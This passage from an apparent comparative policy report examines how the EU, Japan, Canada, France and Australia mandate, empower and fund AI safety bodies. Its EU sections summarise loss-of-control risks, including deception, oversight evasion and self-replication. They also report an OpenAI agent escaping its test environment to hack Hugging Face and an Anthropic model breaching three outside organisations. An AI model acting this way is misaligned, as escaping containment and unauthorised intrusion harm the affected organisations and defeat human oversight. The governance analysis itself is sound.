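The next note, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), went to Evan Solomon, who had become minister of artificial intelligence. It is dated September but covers events up to November 2025. It keeps the background passage on Bletchley, which refers to disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but omits the sentence on alignment and the reserve point about aligning capable systems. The suggested answer in the 2024 note began with the need to ensure the safety of the most powerful systems, whereas the 2025 one begins with the promise of the technology and adds that safety is "critical to building public trust". The 2025 note also includes a new remark that the Paris summit had put more weight on adoption and innovation.

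The second note says less about misaligned AI than the first, and on their own, the edits suggest that Canadian officials had become less worried about it. But the second note also reports that the institute had joined the British institute in a $1 million partnership to fund alignment research, and had begun work on the risks of autonomous agents. The 2025 note still reaches level 2 because of that one clause about funding.

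Both documents have limits as evidence. The 2024 note lists Australia among the countries with safety institutes a year before Australia announced one, so evidently not every word was chosen carefully. A new minister and a new question at the top of the page could explain much of the rewriting.

A month after the launch, Da Mota and Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, criticised the mandate. They argued that the institute should concentrate on the gravest global risks, which countries can only address together, and named loss of control and the misuse of advanced systems. They thought this focus would also put Canada at the centre of the most consequential international discussions. They considered Canada unlikely to produce the next OpenAI, because building the next generation of models might cost tens of billions of dollars, and thought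 it could do better by specialising in safety research and in smaller systems designed to be safe.

The government has not adopted that order of priorities in its published texts. The institute's page still lists fraud and impersonation alongside dangerous systems without ranking them. Its priorities have moved somewhat in the critics' direction. In 2024 they were risk assessment, evaluation and the "ethical governance of synthetic content". For 2025–26 they were risk assessment, the study of how AI systems work and interact with the world, and new techniques for making them safer. Loss of control could fall under any of these priorities, but none mentions it.

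There is a reasonable case for the broader remit. Canadians were already losing money to cloned voices in 2024, and a small institute without a frontier developer at home may do more good working on such fraud than on loss of control, which London and Washington were better placed to study. The choice between the two positions depends on how soon one expects systems that people cannot control. The mandate lists both kinds of risk and leaves that choice open.

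### Systemic risk in EU law

Only the EU has attached a duty to the risk of losing control, and it took three texts. The Commission's founding decision singled out very large models with systemic risks and tasked the AI Office with monitoring "unforeseen risks" from general-purpose models. That is level 1. The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, supplied the definition.

Under Article 3 of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

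If a travel company's chatbot gives a customer the wrong visa advice, the mistake harms the customer but is not a systemic risk, because any weak model could have made it. The risk meets every condition if a new model can find and exploit flaws in power station software and thousands of applications give access to it. Like "frontier AI", the legal category changes as the technology advances, because the test compares a model with the most advanced models of the day. The Act also presumes that models above a threshold of computing power qualify.

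Recital 110 mentions control and alignment, which the definition does not. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. This one begins with familiar dangers, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and false content. It then states that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and that its autonomy and access to tools also affect them. Finally, it lists what "international approaches" had identified so far, including issues of control relating to alignment with human intent, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

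Legislators copied most of that list, taking the words on control and alignment from the Bletchley declaration and the words on self-copying from the Hiroshima code of conduct. Japan, Canada and France had helped to write both documents and Australia had signed the Bletchley declaration, so the phrases are not evidence that Brussels expected more of AI than those countries did. But the EU put the phrases in a statute, where regulators and courts would have to take account of them. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce the risks.

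The Act does not specify how a developer should assess a risk such as loss of control. That guidance is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code in a process that the AI Office organised, and the Commission and the member states endorsed it as adequate a few weeks after publication. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show in another way that it obeys the law.

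The Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking. The first draft, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination as a separate systemic risk, but the final list keeps the risks that grow most clearly with capability.

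To assess loss of control under the chapter, the developer first writes scenarios describing how a model might come to act outside human direction and what harm would follow. It then checks its own model for the capabilities and propensities those scenarios involve. Capabilities include evading oversight, recognising when it is being tested, and automating AI research. Propensities are what the model tends to do, such as pursuing goals its developers did not intend or colluding with other models. The distinction is useful because a model that could deceive its overseers but never does poses a different problem from one that tries and fails.

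Next, the developer runs evaluations, gathers other evidence such as reports of past incidents, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with risk levels it set beforehand, normally in terms of capability, and leaves a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, it must add safeguards, hold back the model or withdraw it. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office.

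The chapter also contains the closest thing to a capability forecast in any of the five founders' texts, although it requires companies to make the forecast. Signatories have to estimate when they expect to have a model that passes the highest risk level any of their existing models has reached. Suppose a developer sets one level at models that can do a day of AI research unaided and the next at models that can do a month of it. If its best model has reached the first level, it has to estimate when a model will reach the second. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and has to explain its assumptions.

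The drafters must have thought that models might soon reach dangerous levels, or the requirement would have been pointless, but they did not need a firm view of the date. The requirement is consistent with officials expecting rapid progress, but also with officials having no idea what to expect and wanting the best-informed people to tell them. Because outside experts did the drafting, the list of risks shows what the Commission was willing to accept as much as what it believed.

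### Comparing the wording

| Founder | Text and date | Key wording | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | METI's launch notice, February 2024 | Methods of "AI Safety evaluation" | 0 |
| Japan | Annual report, March 2026 | "Frontier AI abuse" | 1 |
| Japan | Evaluation guide, July 2026 (guidance) | Observation and control of agents that depart from users' goals | 2 |
| EU | Founding decision, January 2024 | Very large models with systemic risks | 1 |
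| EU | AI Act, recital 110, June 2024 | "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | 2 |
| EU | AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice, July 2025 | Loss of control as a risk that signatories must assess | 3 |
| Canada | The institute's statement of its aims, since November 2024 | Systems that may "hinder human oversight" | 2 |
| Canada | Question Period note, November 2024 (briefing) | Aligning systems with "human-set objectives" | 2 |
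| Canada | Question Period note, late 2025 (briefing) | Funding for research on alignment | 2 |
| France | Launch announcement, January 2025 | Systemic risks in the field of national security | 1 |
| Australia | Ministerial submissions, November 2025 and February 2026 | "Frontier AI models", "failure modes" | 1 |
| Australia | The institute's public page, 2026 | Agents that "act autonomously to pursue goals" | 1 |

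If only mandates count, the EU ranks first, Canada second, France and Australia tie for third, and Japan is last or level with them. If guidance also counts, Japan moves up beside Canada, because a Japanese guidance document discusses uncontrolled AI in far more detail than the Canadian mandate does. The ranking depends so much on which documents are included that it cannot reliably show what governments expect.

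The EU's top ranking is better supported, but the EU ranks first partly because only it was writing a law. To conclude that expectations differed, we would need to know that the Australian or Japanese government had considered a similar duty and rejected it because it thought the danger was remote.

The newer texts are mostly about agents, AI systems that act on their own, which the 2024 mandates hardly mentioned. By mid-2026 officials in Japan, Canada, Australia and the EU had all written about agents, after companies had started selling them. This suggests that official wording tends to follow what AI can already do. Officials did not commit in any of these texts to a prediction of how capable AI will become, or by when.

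## Legal powers and access to the models

An institute meant to catch dangerous capabilities needs access to a model before release, because once the public can use a model, attackers can too. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can copy and run it, and nobody can undo the release. Officials can test a model already on sale by opening an account, but to test it earlier they need the developer's consent or a law that grants access. Of the five founders, only the EU has such a law, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies inside a company's laboratory.

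### From notification to fines in the EU

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. The rules cover any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the Act with recent amendments marked. An American company that sells access to its model in Germany therefore has the same duties as a German one.

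*Article 52*, in the European Commission's official online edition of the AI Act, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or is known to be on course to meet them. Companies set aside computing power before training, so they usually know in advance that a model will meet the conditions, and the Commission can learn of it while it is still in training. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the conditions. If the developer does not notify it, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk.

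After that, most of the duties fall on the developer. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, a developer whose model poses systemic risk must also report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and run evaluations that include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Officials normally read about these tests and do not run their own.

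Article 89 lets the Office monitor whether developers comply. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Office through a form that the Commission opened in July 2026 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a formal alert about a systemic risk.

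If the Office has doubts, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and then request documents. A request under the European Commission's *Article 91* must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may appoint outside experts to test the model. The Commission can request access through an API, an interface that lets other programs send the model questions, or through other technical means, including the source code.

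What testers can learn about a model depends on their access to it. If they have only the public interface, they may not be able to tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. With the weights, they can examine the model's internal workings or retrain it to find out what it can do without safeguards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows testers' access to include the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company stop logging the tests, so that it cannot learn what the testers tried.

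If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the European Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Article 93 of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission tell a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to give it access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

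In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order temporary measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the developer must appear at first sight to have broken the Act. None of the other four founders has the power to stop the release of a model. The Commission's power is still much weaker than a licensing requirement, because an AI developer may release a model unless the Commission steps in, whereas a drug company has to wait for approval before selling a medicine.

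### The first four months of enforcement

The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In the year between, the Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Officials describe these talks as their "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and say that they will continue, with the new powers for cases where talks are not enough.

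Until August, access therefore depended on developers' goodwill even in the EU. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said at the time that information requests and access to models would become mandatory in August.

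Legislators amended the Act just before the powers took effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published during the negotiations, noted that the delay did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. The Commission's online edition marks amended passages, and Articles 91 and 92 are unmarked.

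The Omnibus widened the Office's authority over products built on models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that this authority now covers AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines, and that the Office has new investigatory powers. Legislators kept the Act's powers over the strongest models while simplifying the rest of it. This is weaker evidence of alarm than writing those powers would be, because keeping an article takes much less effort.

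The Office used the new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that officials asked how companies prevent theft of their models "by either people or other AI systems", what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The question about theft by AI systems suggests that officials thought such theft possible, but AI agents had already broken into other organisations' computers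 that summer, so it is evidence of what officials had learned more than of what they had foreseen.

The first serious test of the law came after an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

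According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The EU AI Office had opened no formal case by 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their replies. The Office may have done more than the public knows, since it can evaluate a model without opening proceedings.

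The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, which would be an obstacle to a case. Both break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers think the law doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The dispute is over whether a company that already sells models in the EU must also assess the risks of models it is still testing.

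Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not specify when an evaluation may start, but it does not expressly allow one before release either, and a developer could cite the research exemption to resist. If the exemption applies, the Office may be notified that a company is training a powerful model and yet have no remedy when the model escapes from the laboratory, which would be a serious gap for a body built around loss of control.

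In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including the AI researcher Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. They do not dispute that the Commission has the legal power to check these claims.

### The computing threshold as a forecast

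Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. At 10^15 operations per second each, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in 10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 10^4) = 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days.

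Legislators assumed that computation is a reasonable stand-in for capability and that the most advanced models of 2023 marked the level at which officials should start to worry. They needed a figure that a company could calculate before a model was finished, when its capabilities could not yet be tested.

The threshold quickly became outdated as a forecast of which models would count as the most advanced. The research group Epoch AI regards GPT-4, from March 2023, as the first model trained at that scale. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 such models, and the total must be higher now. The 30-odd companies that received requests in August can't be used to estimate that total, because some of them make models below the threshold.

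The forecast can also be wrong in the other direction. If better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. It would fall far below the threshold but be as capable as the models legislators had in mind.

Legislators expected some of this, so Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary. The Commission does so through delegated acts, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the member states can block. It can also designate a model below the threshold, considering test results, the number of users and the tools the model can operate. The Commission's research centre has been studying how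 to classify models better.

The updating clause shows that legislators expected the link between computation and capability to change. It is not strong evidence that they expected very powerful AI, since EU laws often let the Commission revise technical figures. The Act is also ambiguous about what an update should achieve. It defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold as those models improve. But a model that can help an amateur attack a power grid is still dangerous after stronger models appear, so anyone worried about such attacks would want to keep or lower the threshold.

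### Four bodies without power to compel

Australian officials were the most explicit about their institute's limits. In February 2026 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers that the institute "has no statutory powers" and is not a compliance or enforcement body. It passes evidence to the responsible regulators and agencies and tracks what they do about it. Australia's AI Safety Institute says the country's approach rests on existing laws about privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination. A regulator might use those laws against a company whose chatbot cheats customers, but they give the institute no right to see an unreleased model.

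Japan's institute has a similar role. Its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes it as an organisation that supports the government's efforts and serves as a hub for information. The factsheet adds that Japan promotes AI safety mainly through "soft law", or non-binding guidelines. *Post Election Japan*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the institute is not a regulator and issues no fines or approvals.

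The Canadian government tasked its institute with overseeing and funding research but gave it no authority over companies. It had tried to create such authority separately through the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have let a minister order audits and stop the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill lapsed when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, two months after the institute's launch, leaving the institute without a regulator it might have worked beside.

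INESIA's three areas of work do not include a right to demand access to a model. Its founders had little scope to include one, because Article 88 of the EU AI Act reserves enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models for the Commission. France keeps its own powers over national security, which could in principle give its security services access to a model, including one made by Mistral. INESIA would still need the help of those services or the developer's consent to get access.

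### Access by agreement

An institute without legal powers can only ask developers for access to their models. Australia's institute states that it works with frontier developers on safety and security under memorandums of understanding, which usually record what both sides intend to do but aren't legally binding. It mentions the memorandums in a single line, without naming the companies or describing the terms. An outsider therefore can't tell whether its testers see models before release, how long they have to test them, whether they can publish what they find, or what happens if a company changes its mind.

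Those details would reveal more about expectations than the existence of the memorandums does. For comparison, the American institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for access to major new models before and after release. A government that negotiated for the same terms would be acting as if a new model might be dangerous as soon as it is released. An Australian memorandum that provided only for shared research and an annual meeting would be consistent with almost any view of AI.

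Canada and Japan also depend on companies' agreement, but outsiders can't easily find out what the companies have agreed to. The Japanese institute's self-description in its factsheet mentions gathering information and joining international work, but no agreement with a developer.

Japan has also relied on another voluntary arrangement, a G7 questionnaire on how AI developers follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. The OECD publishes the answers. By March 2026, 25 organisations had responded, nine of them Japanese companies. Officials in Tokyo can read how a company says it manages risk, but they get only the information available to the public and cannot test anything under this arrangement.

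Joint testing is another route, and Australia's institute has contributed to several exercises through the international network. They have covered general testing methods, performance in different languages, and risks from agents. A small institute can learn from more experienced colleagues in these exercises, and its own specialists can check how well a test works in their language. But the exercises are mainly meant to improve measurement, so they do not replace a right to examine a particular model before its launch.

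Governments also have influence as customers. Hogan Lovells reports that Japan planned to give more than 100,000 officials access to a generative AI platform from around May 2026, and the firm expects this to shape what companies must demonstrate about security and logging. A supplier that wants the contract has a reason to answer questions even when no law requires it to. This influence works best for finished products, because a ministry choosing an office assistant has little reason to ask what the developer is training next.

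### Do weak powers show modest expectations?

Four of the five bodies lack legal powers, perhaps because their founders did not expect dangerous AI. Another possible explanation is that countries with few frontier developers cannot compel them, so a legal power would be useless even if the government were alarmed.

The EU does not fit the second explanation well. It also has few frontier developers, but American companies that want to sell to its roughly 450 million people have answered its requests. The value of the market therefore matters more than the location of the laboratory. Australia, with fewer than 30 million people, has a far smaller market to withhold. But a country need not be as large as the EU to try to regulate foreign developers. South Korea has less than half of Japan's population, and its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of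 the largest models, including foreign ones.

Japan could probably have imposed similar duties, so lack of leverage is a poor explanation for why it didn't. A preference for guidelines and rapid adoption fits better. The factsheet introduces Japan's 2025 AI law by noting that the country had been slow to develop and use AI and that many people were worried about the risks. Modest expectations of AI capability are also a plausible part of the explanation, since a government that expected uncontrollable systems within a few years would have had more reason to insist on access to them. Officials may also have thought that laws would be out of date by the time they took effect.

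The lack of legal powers in Canada and France is not much evidence of how capable officials expected AI to become, because a Canadian bill ran out of time and EU law constrained France. Weak leverage over AI companies is most convincing as an explanation in Australia, where the market is small, although the plan for a regulator in November 2026 suggests that officials did not think weak leverage ruled out regulation.

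The EU's stronger powers do not suggest exceptional alarm. Requests for information, temporary measures and fines based on turnover are standard tools that the Commission also uses against online platforms. A developer that mishandles systemic risk can be fined up to 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for a company whose recruitment software breaks the rules on high-risk systems. The maximum is 6% for large platforms under the Digital Services Act and 7% for banned uses of AI, such as manipulating people in harmful ways.

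The EU's provisions on early notification and access to model weights suggest, more strongly than its fines do, that lawmakers thought a model could be dangerous in itself. An official who expected AI to cause only familiar consumer harms would have little reason to ask about a model before it went on sale, or to demand the means to examine it as closely as its developer can.

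## Budgets, staff and computing power

An institute needs skilled testers and computing power to make use of a right to examine AI models, and both cost money every year. Australia, Canada and Japan have published funding figures for their institutes. The best public figures for the EU AI Office are headcounts, and the French government does not seem to have published funding or staff figures for INESIA.

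### The published figures

In its mid-year budget update for 2025–26, the Australian government gave the Department of Industry, Science and Resources A$29.8 million over four years to establish the institute, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30 to sustain it. Press reports of the first sum range from A$29.4 million to A$30 million. The later figure is only 6% above the A$7.45 million average for the first four years, roughly what ordinary inflation would add. Officials were therefore planning for an institute that would be no bigger at the end of the decade than at the start. Finance officials often extend a programme at the same level when they have no better estimate, and any later budget can change it. Still, a government that expected the danger from AI to multiply within four years would have had a reason to plan for growth. The institute's headcount does not seem to be public.

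At the launch, the Government of Canada announced an initial budget of C$50 million over five years. About C$27 million of it goes to the research programme at CIFAR, which leaves about C$4.6 million a year for the government's own office and the National Research Council's projects. In the briefing note for Evan Solomon in late 2025, officials at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada still called the C$50 million an "initial investment", which suggests that more might follow, but no addition had been reported by July 2026. Like Australia, Canada does not appear to have published a headcount.

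Japan's figures have changed the most. The Japan AI Safety Institute had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in six teams in March 2026, according to the Japanese edition of its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026). Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 in April in a draft plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). That number overstates the institute's capacity because it includes people with a second post, for example at the agency that hosts the institute or at the research institute RIKEN. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings.

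Funding has grown much faster than staff. Japan's supplementary budget, which adds to the main budget, provided ¥380 million for the country's AI safety institute in fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it in fiscal 2025, about 23 times as much.

*Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (Asia News Network, 2025) reported a draft national plan to double the institute's staff "immediately". On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, on a par with Britain. That day a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for 60 as a first step. Nearly four months later the institute still had 31, and the Cabinet Office was asking ministries to lend it 13 officials for one or two years. Five of them would write safety guidelines for sectors such as healthcare and finance, three would work on AI security and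 national security, and three would handle administration. The plan is to have 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, so Takaichi's 200 would come after the period it covers.

In mid-2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people in total, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts there during 2027. A separate budget for the safety unit does not appear to be public.

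The office started small but has grown quickly. In a column written about six months before the rules on general-purpose models began to apply, the German MEP Axel Voss counted around 85 staff, only about 30 of them working on the AI Act, and called for more than 200. Later, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the total above 125 and reported a plan to add 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought it to about 160, which the office had apparently not reached when Virkkunen gave her figure. Some of the growth is for other work. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the office was seeking 53 more staff to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox.

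INESIA's four members employ the people who do its work. The closest budget line is for the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which jointly leads INESIA. A French Senate report on the 2026 budget lists 18 new posts for the secretariat, in a programme where three other offices lose 25. The state was protecting security work while making cuts elsewhere, but the posts cover everything the secretariat does, so it is unclear how many, if any, are for AI.

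French spending on AI as a whole suggests caution about announced sums. France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the state had planned to spend €1.1 billion on its AI strategy in 2023–2025, a third less than it first announced. By the end of June 2025 it had spent 35% of that, or about €385 million, because most schemes started slowly. The auditors also found that the government had to redirect money to generative AI, which it had not anticipated when it drew up the strategy in 2021, so in this case the budget lagged the technology by a year or more.

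### Putting the sums on one scale

The comparison divides each sum by the number of years it covers, converts it to US dollars, and divides the result by the population. The exchange rates are rounded to US$0.70 for both the Australian and the Canadian dollar, and ¥160 to the US dollar. An error of 10% in any of them would not change the conclusions.

Australia's A$29.8 million over four years is A$7.45 million a year, or US$5.2 million at an exchange rate of 0.70. That is 19 US cents for each of its 28 million people. Canada's C$50 million over five years is US$7 million a year at the same rate, or 17 cents for each of its 41 million people. Japan has two rows because one supplementary budget was much larger than the other. Each row treats the sum as one year's money, which overstates the yearly rate if officials spend it over a longer period.

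The British and Singaporean figures come from *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026) by Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney. Weatherall puts Britain's allocation in its 2025 spending review at around A$460 million in total and Singapore's at around A$11 million a year. The table spreads the British sum over four years to match the Australian one. Over three years, it would be US$107 million a year.

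| Institute | Published sum | US$ per year | Residents | US$ per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.8 million over 4 years | 5.2 million | 28 million | 0.19 |
| Canada | C$50 million over 5 years | 7.0 million | 41 million | 0.17 |
| Japan, fiscal 2024 supplementary | ¥380 million | 2.4 million | 123 million | 0.02 |
| Japan, fiscal 2025 supplementary | ¥8.8 billion | 55 million | 123 million | 0.45 |
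| UK | A$460 million, taken over 4 years | 81 million | 69 million | 1.17 |
| Singapore | A$11 million a year | 7.7 million | 6 million | 1.28 |

Australia and Canada spend almost the same per resident, and Britain spends six or seven times as much as either. Singapore spends more per resident than Britain, although its total budget is only slightly larger than Canada's. Spending per resident, shown in the last column, is a better measure of how much effort a government is making, but the total matters more for what an institute can do, because testing a model costs as much for 6 million people as for 60 million.

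The EU's safety unit can only enter this comparison with a guess. If each of its 40 people cost US$200,000 a year including overheads, the unit would cost US$8 million, less than two cents for each of the EU's 450 million residents. Headcounts avoid the guess:

| Body | Staff | Date | Staff per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute | 31, some with a second post | April 2026 | 0.25 |
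| EU AI Office, safety unit | over 40 | mid-2026 | 0.09 |
| EU AI Office, all staff | over 140 | mid-2026 | 0.31 |
| UK AISI | over 200, of whom 90 are specialists | September 2025 | 2.9 |

The British figures are from the Cabinet Office, which also reports a target of 300. Voss complained that one country had five times the EU's capacity for overseeing AI. The two EU units whose work is closest to the British institute's have 71 people, so the ratio is now nearer three to one. Staff counts vary widely by source. In March 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute put the whole EU office at about 60 people, less than half of Virkkunen's figure, perhaps because it left out staff who promote AI or help companies use it.

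These budgets are tiny compared with what developers spend. Weatherall puts OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 at US$19 billion, or about US$2.2 million an hour. At that rate, OpenAI spent the equivalent of the Australian institute's yearly budget every two and a half hours, the Canadian institute's in just over three hours, and the British institute's in a day and a half. Safety institutes don't need to match this spending, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but they recruit from the same small pool of specialists as developers.

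### What the money buys

Salaries are likely to be the largest part of a small institute's costs, accounting for most of its spending. As an invented example, suppose that an Australian official costs A$200,000 a year, including pension and office space, and that the institute spends a fifth of its annual budget on computers and secure rooms. The remaining A$5.96 million would pay for about 30 people, or about 12 if the institute had to offer A$500,000 to attract people who could work for a developer.

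Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers that it would recruit under ordinary public service procedures, and that new staff would be bound by the service's rules on security and conflicts of interest. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that many Australian experts were enthusiastic about the institute but feared that red tape would keep the best candidates away. In Japan, the ruling party's committee asked that the institute be allowed to pay specialists more than civil servants and set their salaries flexibly. The British institute has hired professors and former employees of Google and OpenAI. The European Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds, and its safety unit attracted Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, according to Transformer.

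How much computing power an institute needs depends on the kind of test. If testers use the developer's interface, the model runs on the developer's chips and the institute pays for usage. To test the weights directly, the institute needs enough hardware to run the model, unless it borrows the developer's. Failure First, a small research blog, argues that Australia's institute will depend on developers' infrastructure for this second kind of test for the foreseeable future. That seems right at current funding. Britain's institute has priority access to public computing, while Japan set aside part of the ¥8.8 billion for computing and for work towards a dedicated test bed. None of the five founders appears to have published how much computing power its body can use.

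Officials also have to protect the models they test and the tests themselves. Thieves may want a model's weights, and a test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent may itself contain dangerous information. Japan's planners want to use the country's security-clearance system for the institute's information, and the Australian department has to buy its computer systems under the government's protective security rules. Security takes up a larger share of a small institute's budget, because a secure room costs about the same for five testers as for fifty.

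Little public information exists on the cost of evaluating a single frontier model, so the numbers in this example are invented. A team gives an AI agent 300 tasks, such as breaking into a test network, and lets it attempt each one ten times because its results vary from one attempt to the next. If each attempt uses US$30 of computing, the 3,000 attempts cost US$90,000. Evaluating twelve models a year would cost about US$1.1 million, a fifth of the Australian budget, not counting the staff who write the tasks and read the results. Longer tasks cost more per attempt, so evaluations become more expensive as agents become able to work alone for longer.

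Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that the country's AI safety institute could not build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself because it lacked the people and the budget. The institute had relied on research done at partner institutes and, more recently, on contractors such as the electronics company NEC. As a result, the Cabinet Office concluded, it had produced only guides for companies. This supports the view that Japan's early mandate was modest as much because of limited resources as because of a belief that AI was harmless.

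More money will not quickly turn Japan's institute into a testing laboratory, because much of it will go to outside organisations. The ¥8.8 billion comes to ¥284 million (about US$1.8 million) for each of the institute's 31 people, far more than they could spend on their own work. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan for part of the money, calls for private companies to work under contract, producing a guide to AI agents, a tool for assessing them, three datasets and an evaluation program, and studying how the state might certify AI systems as safe.

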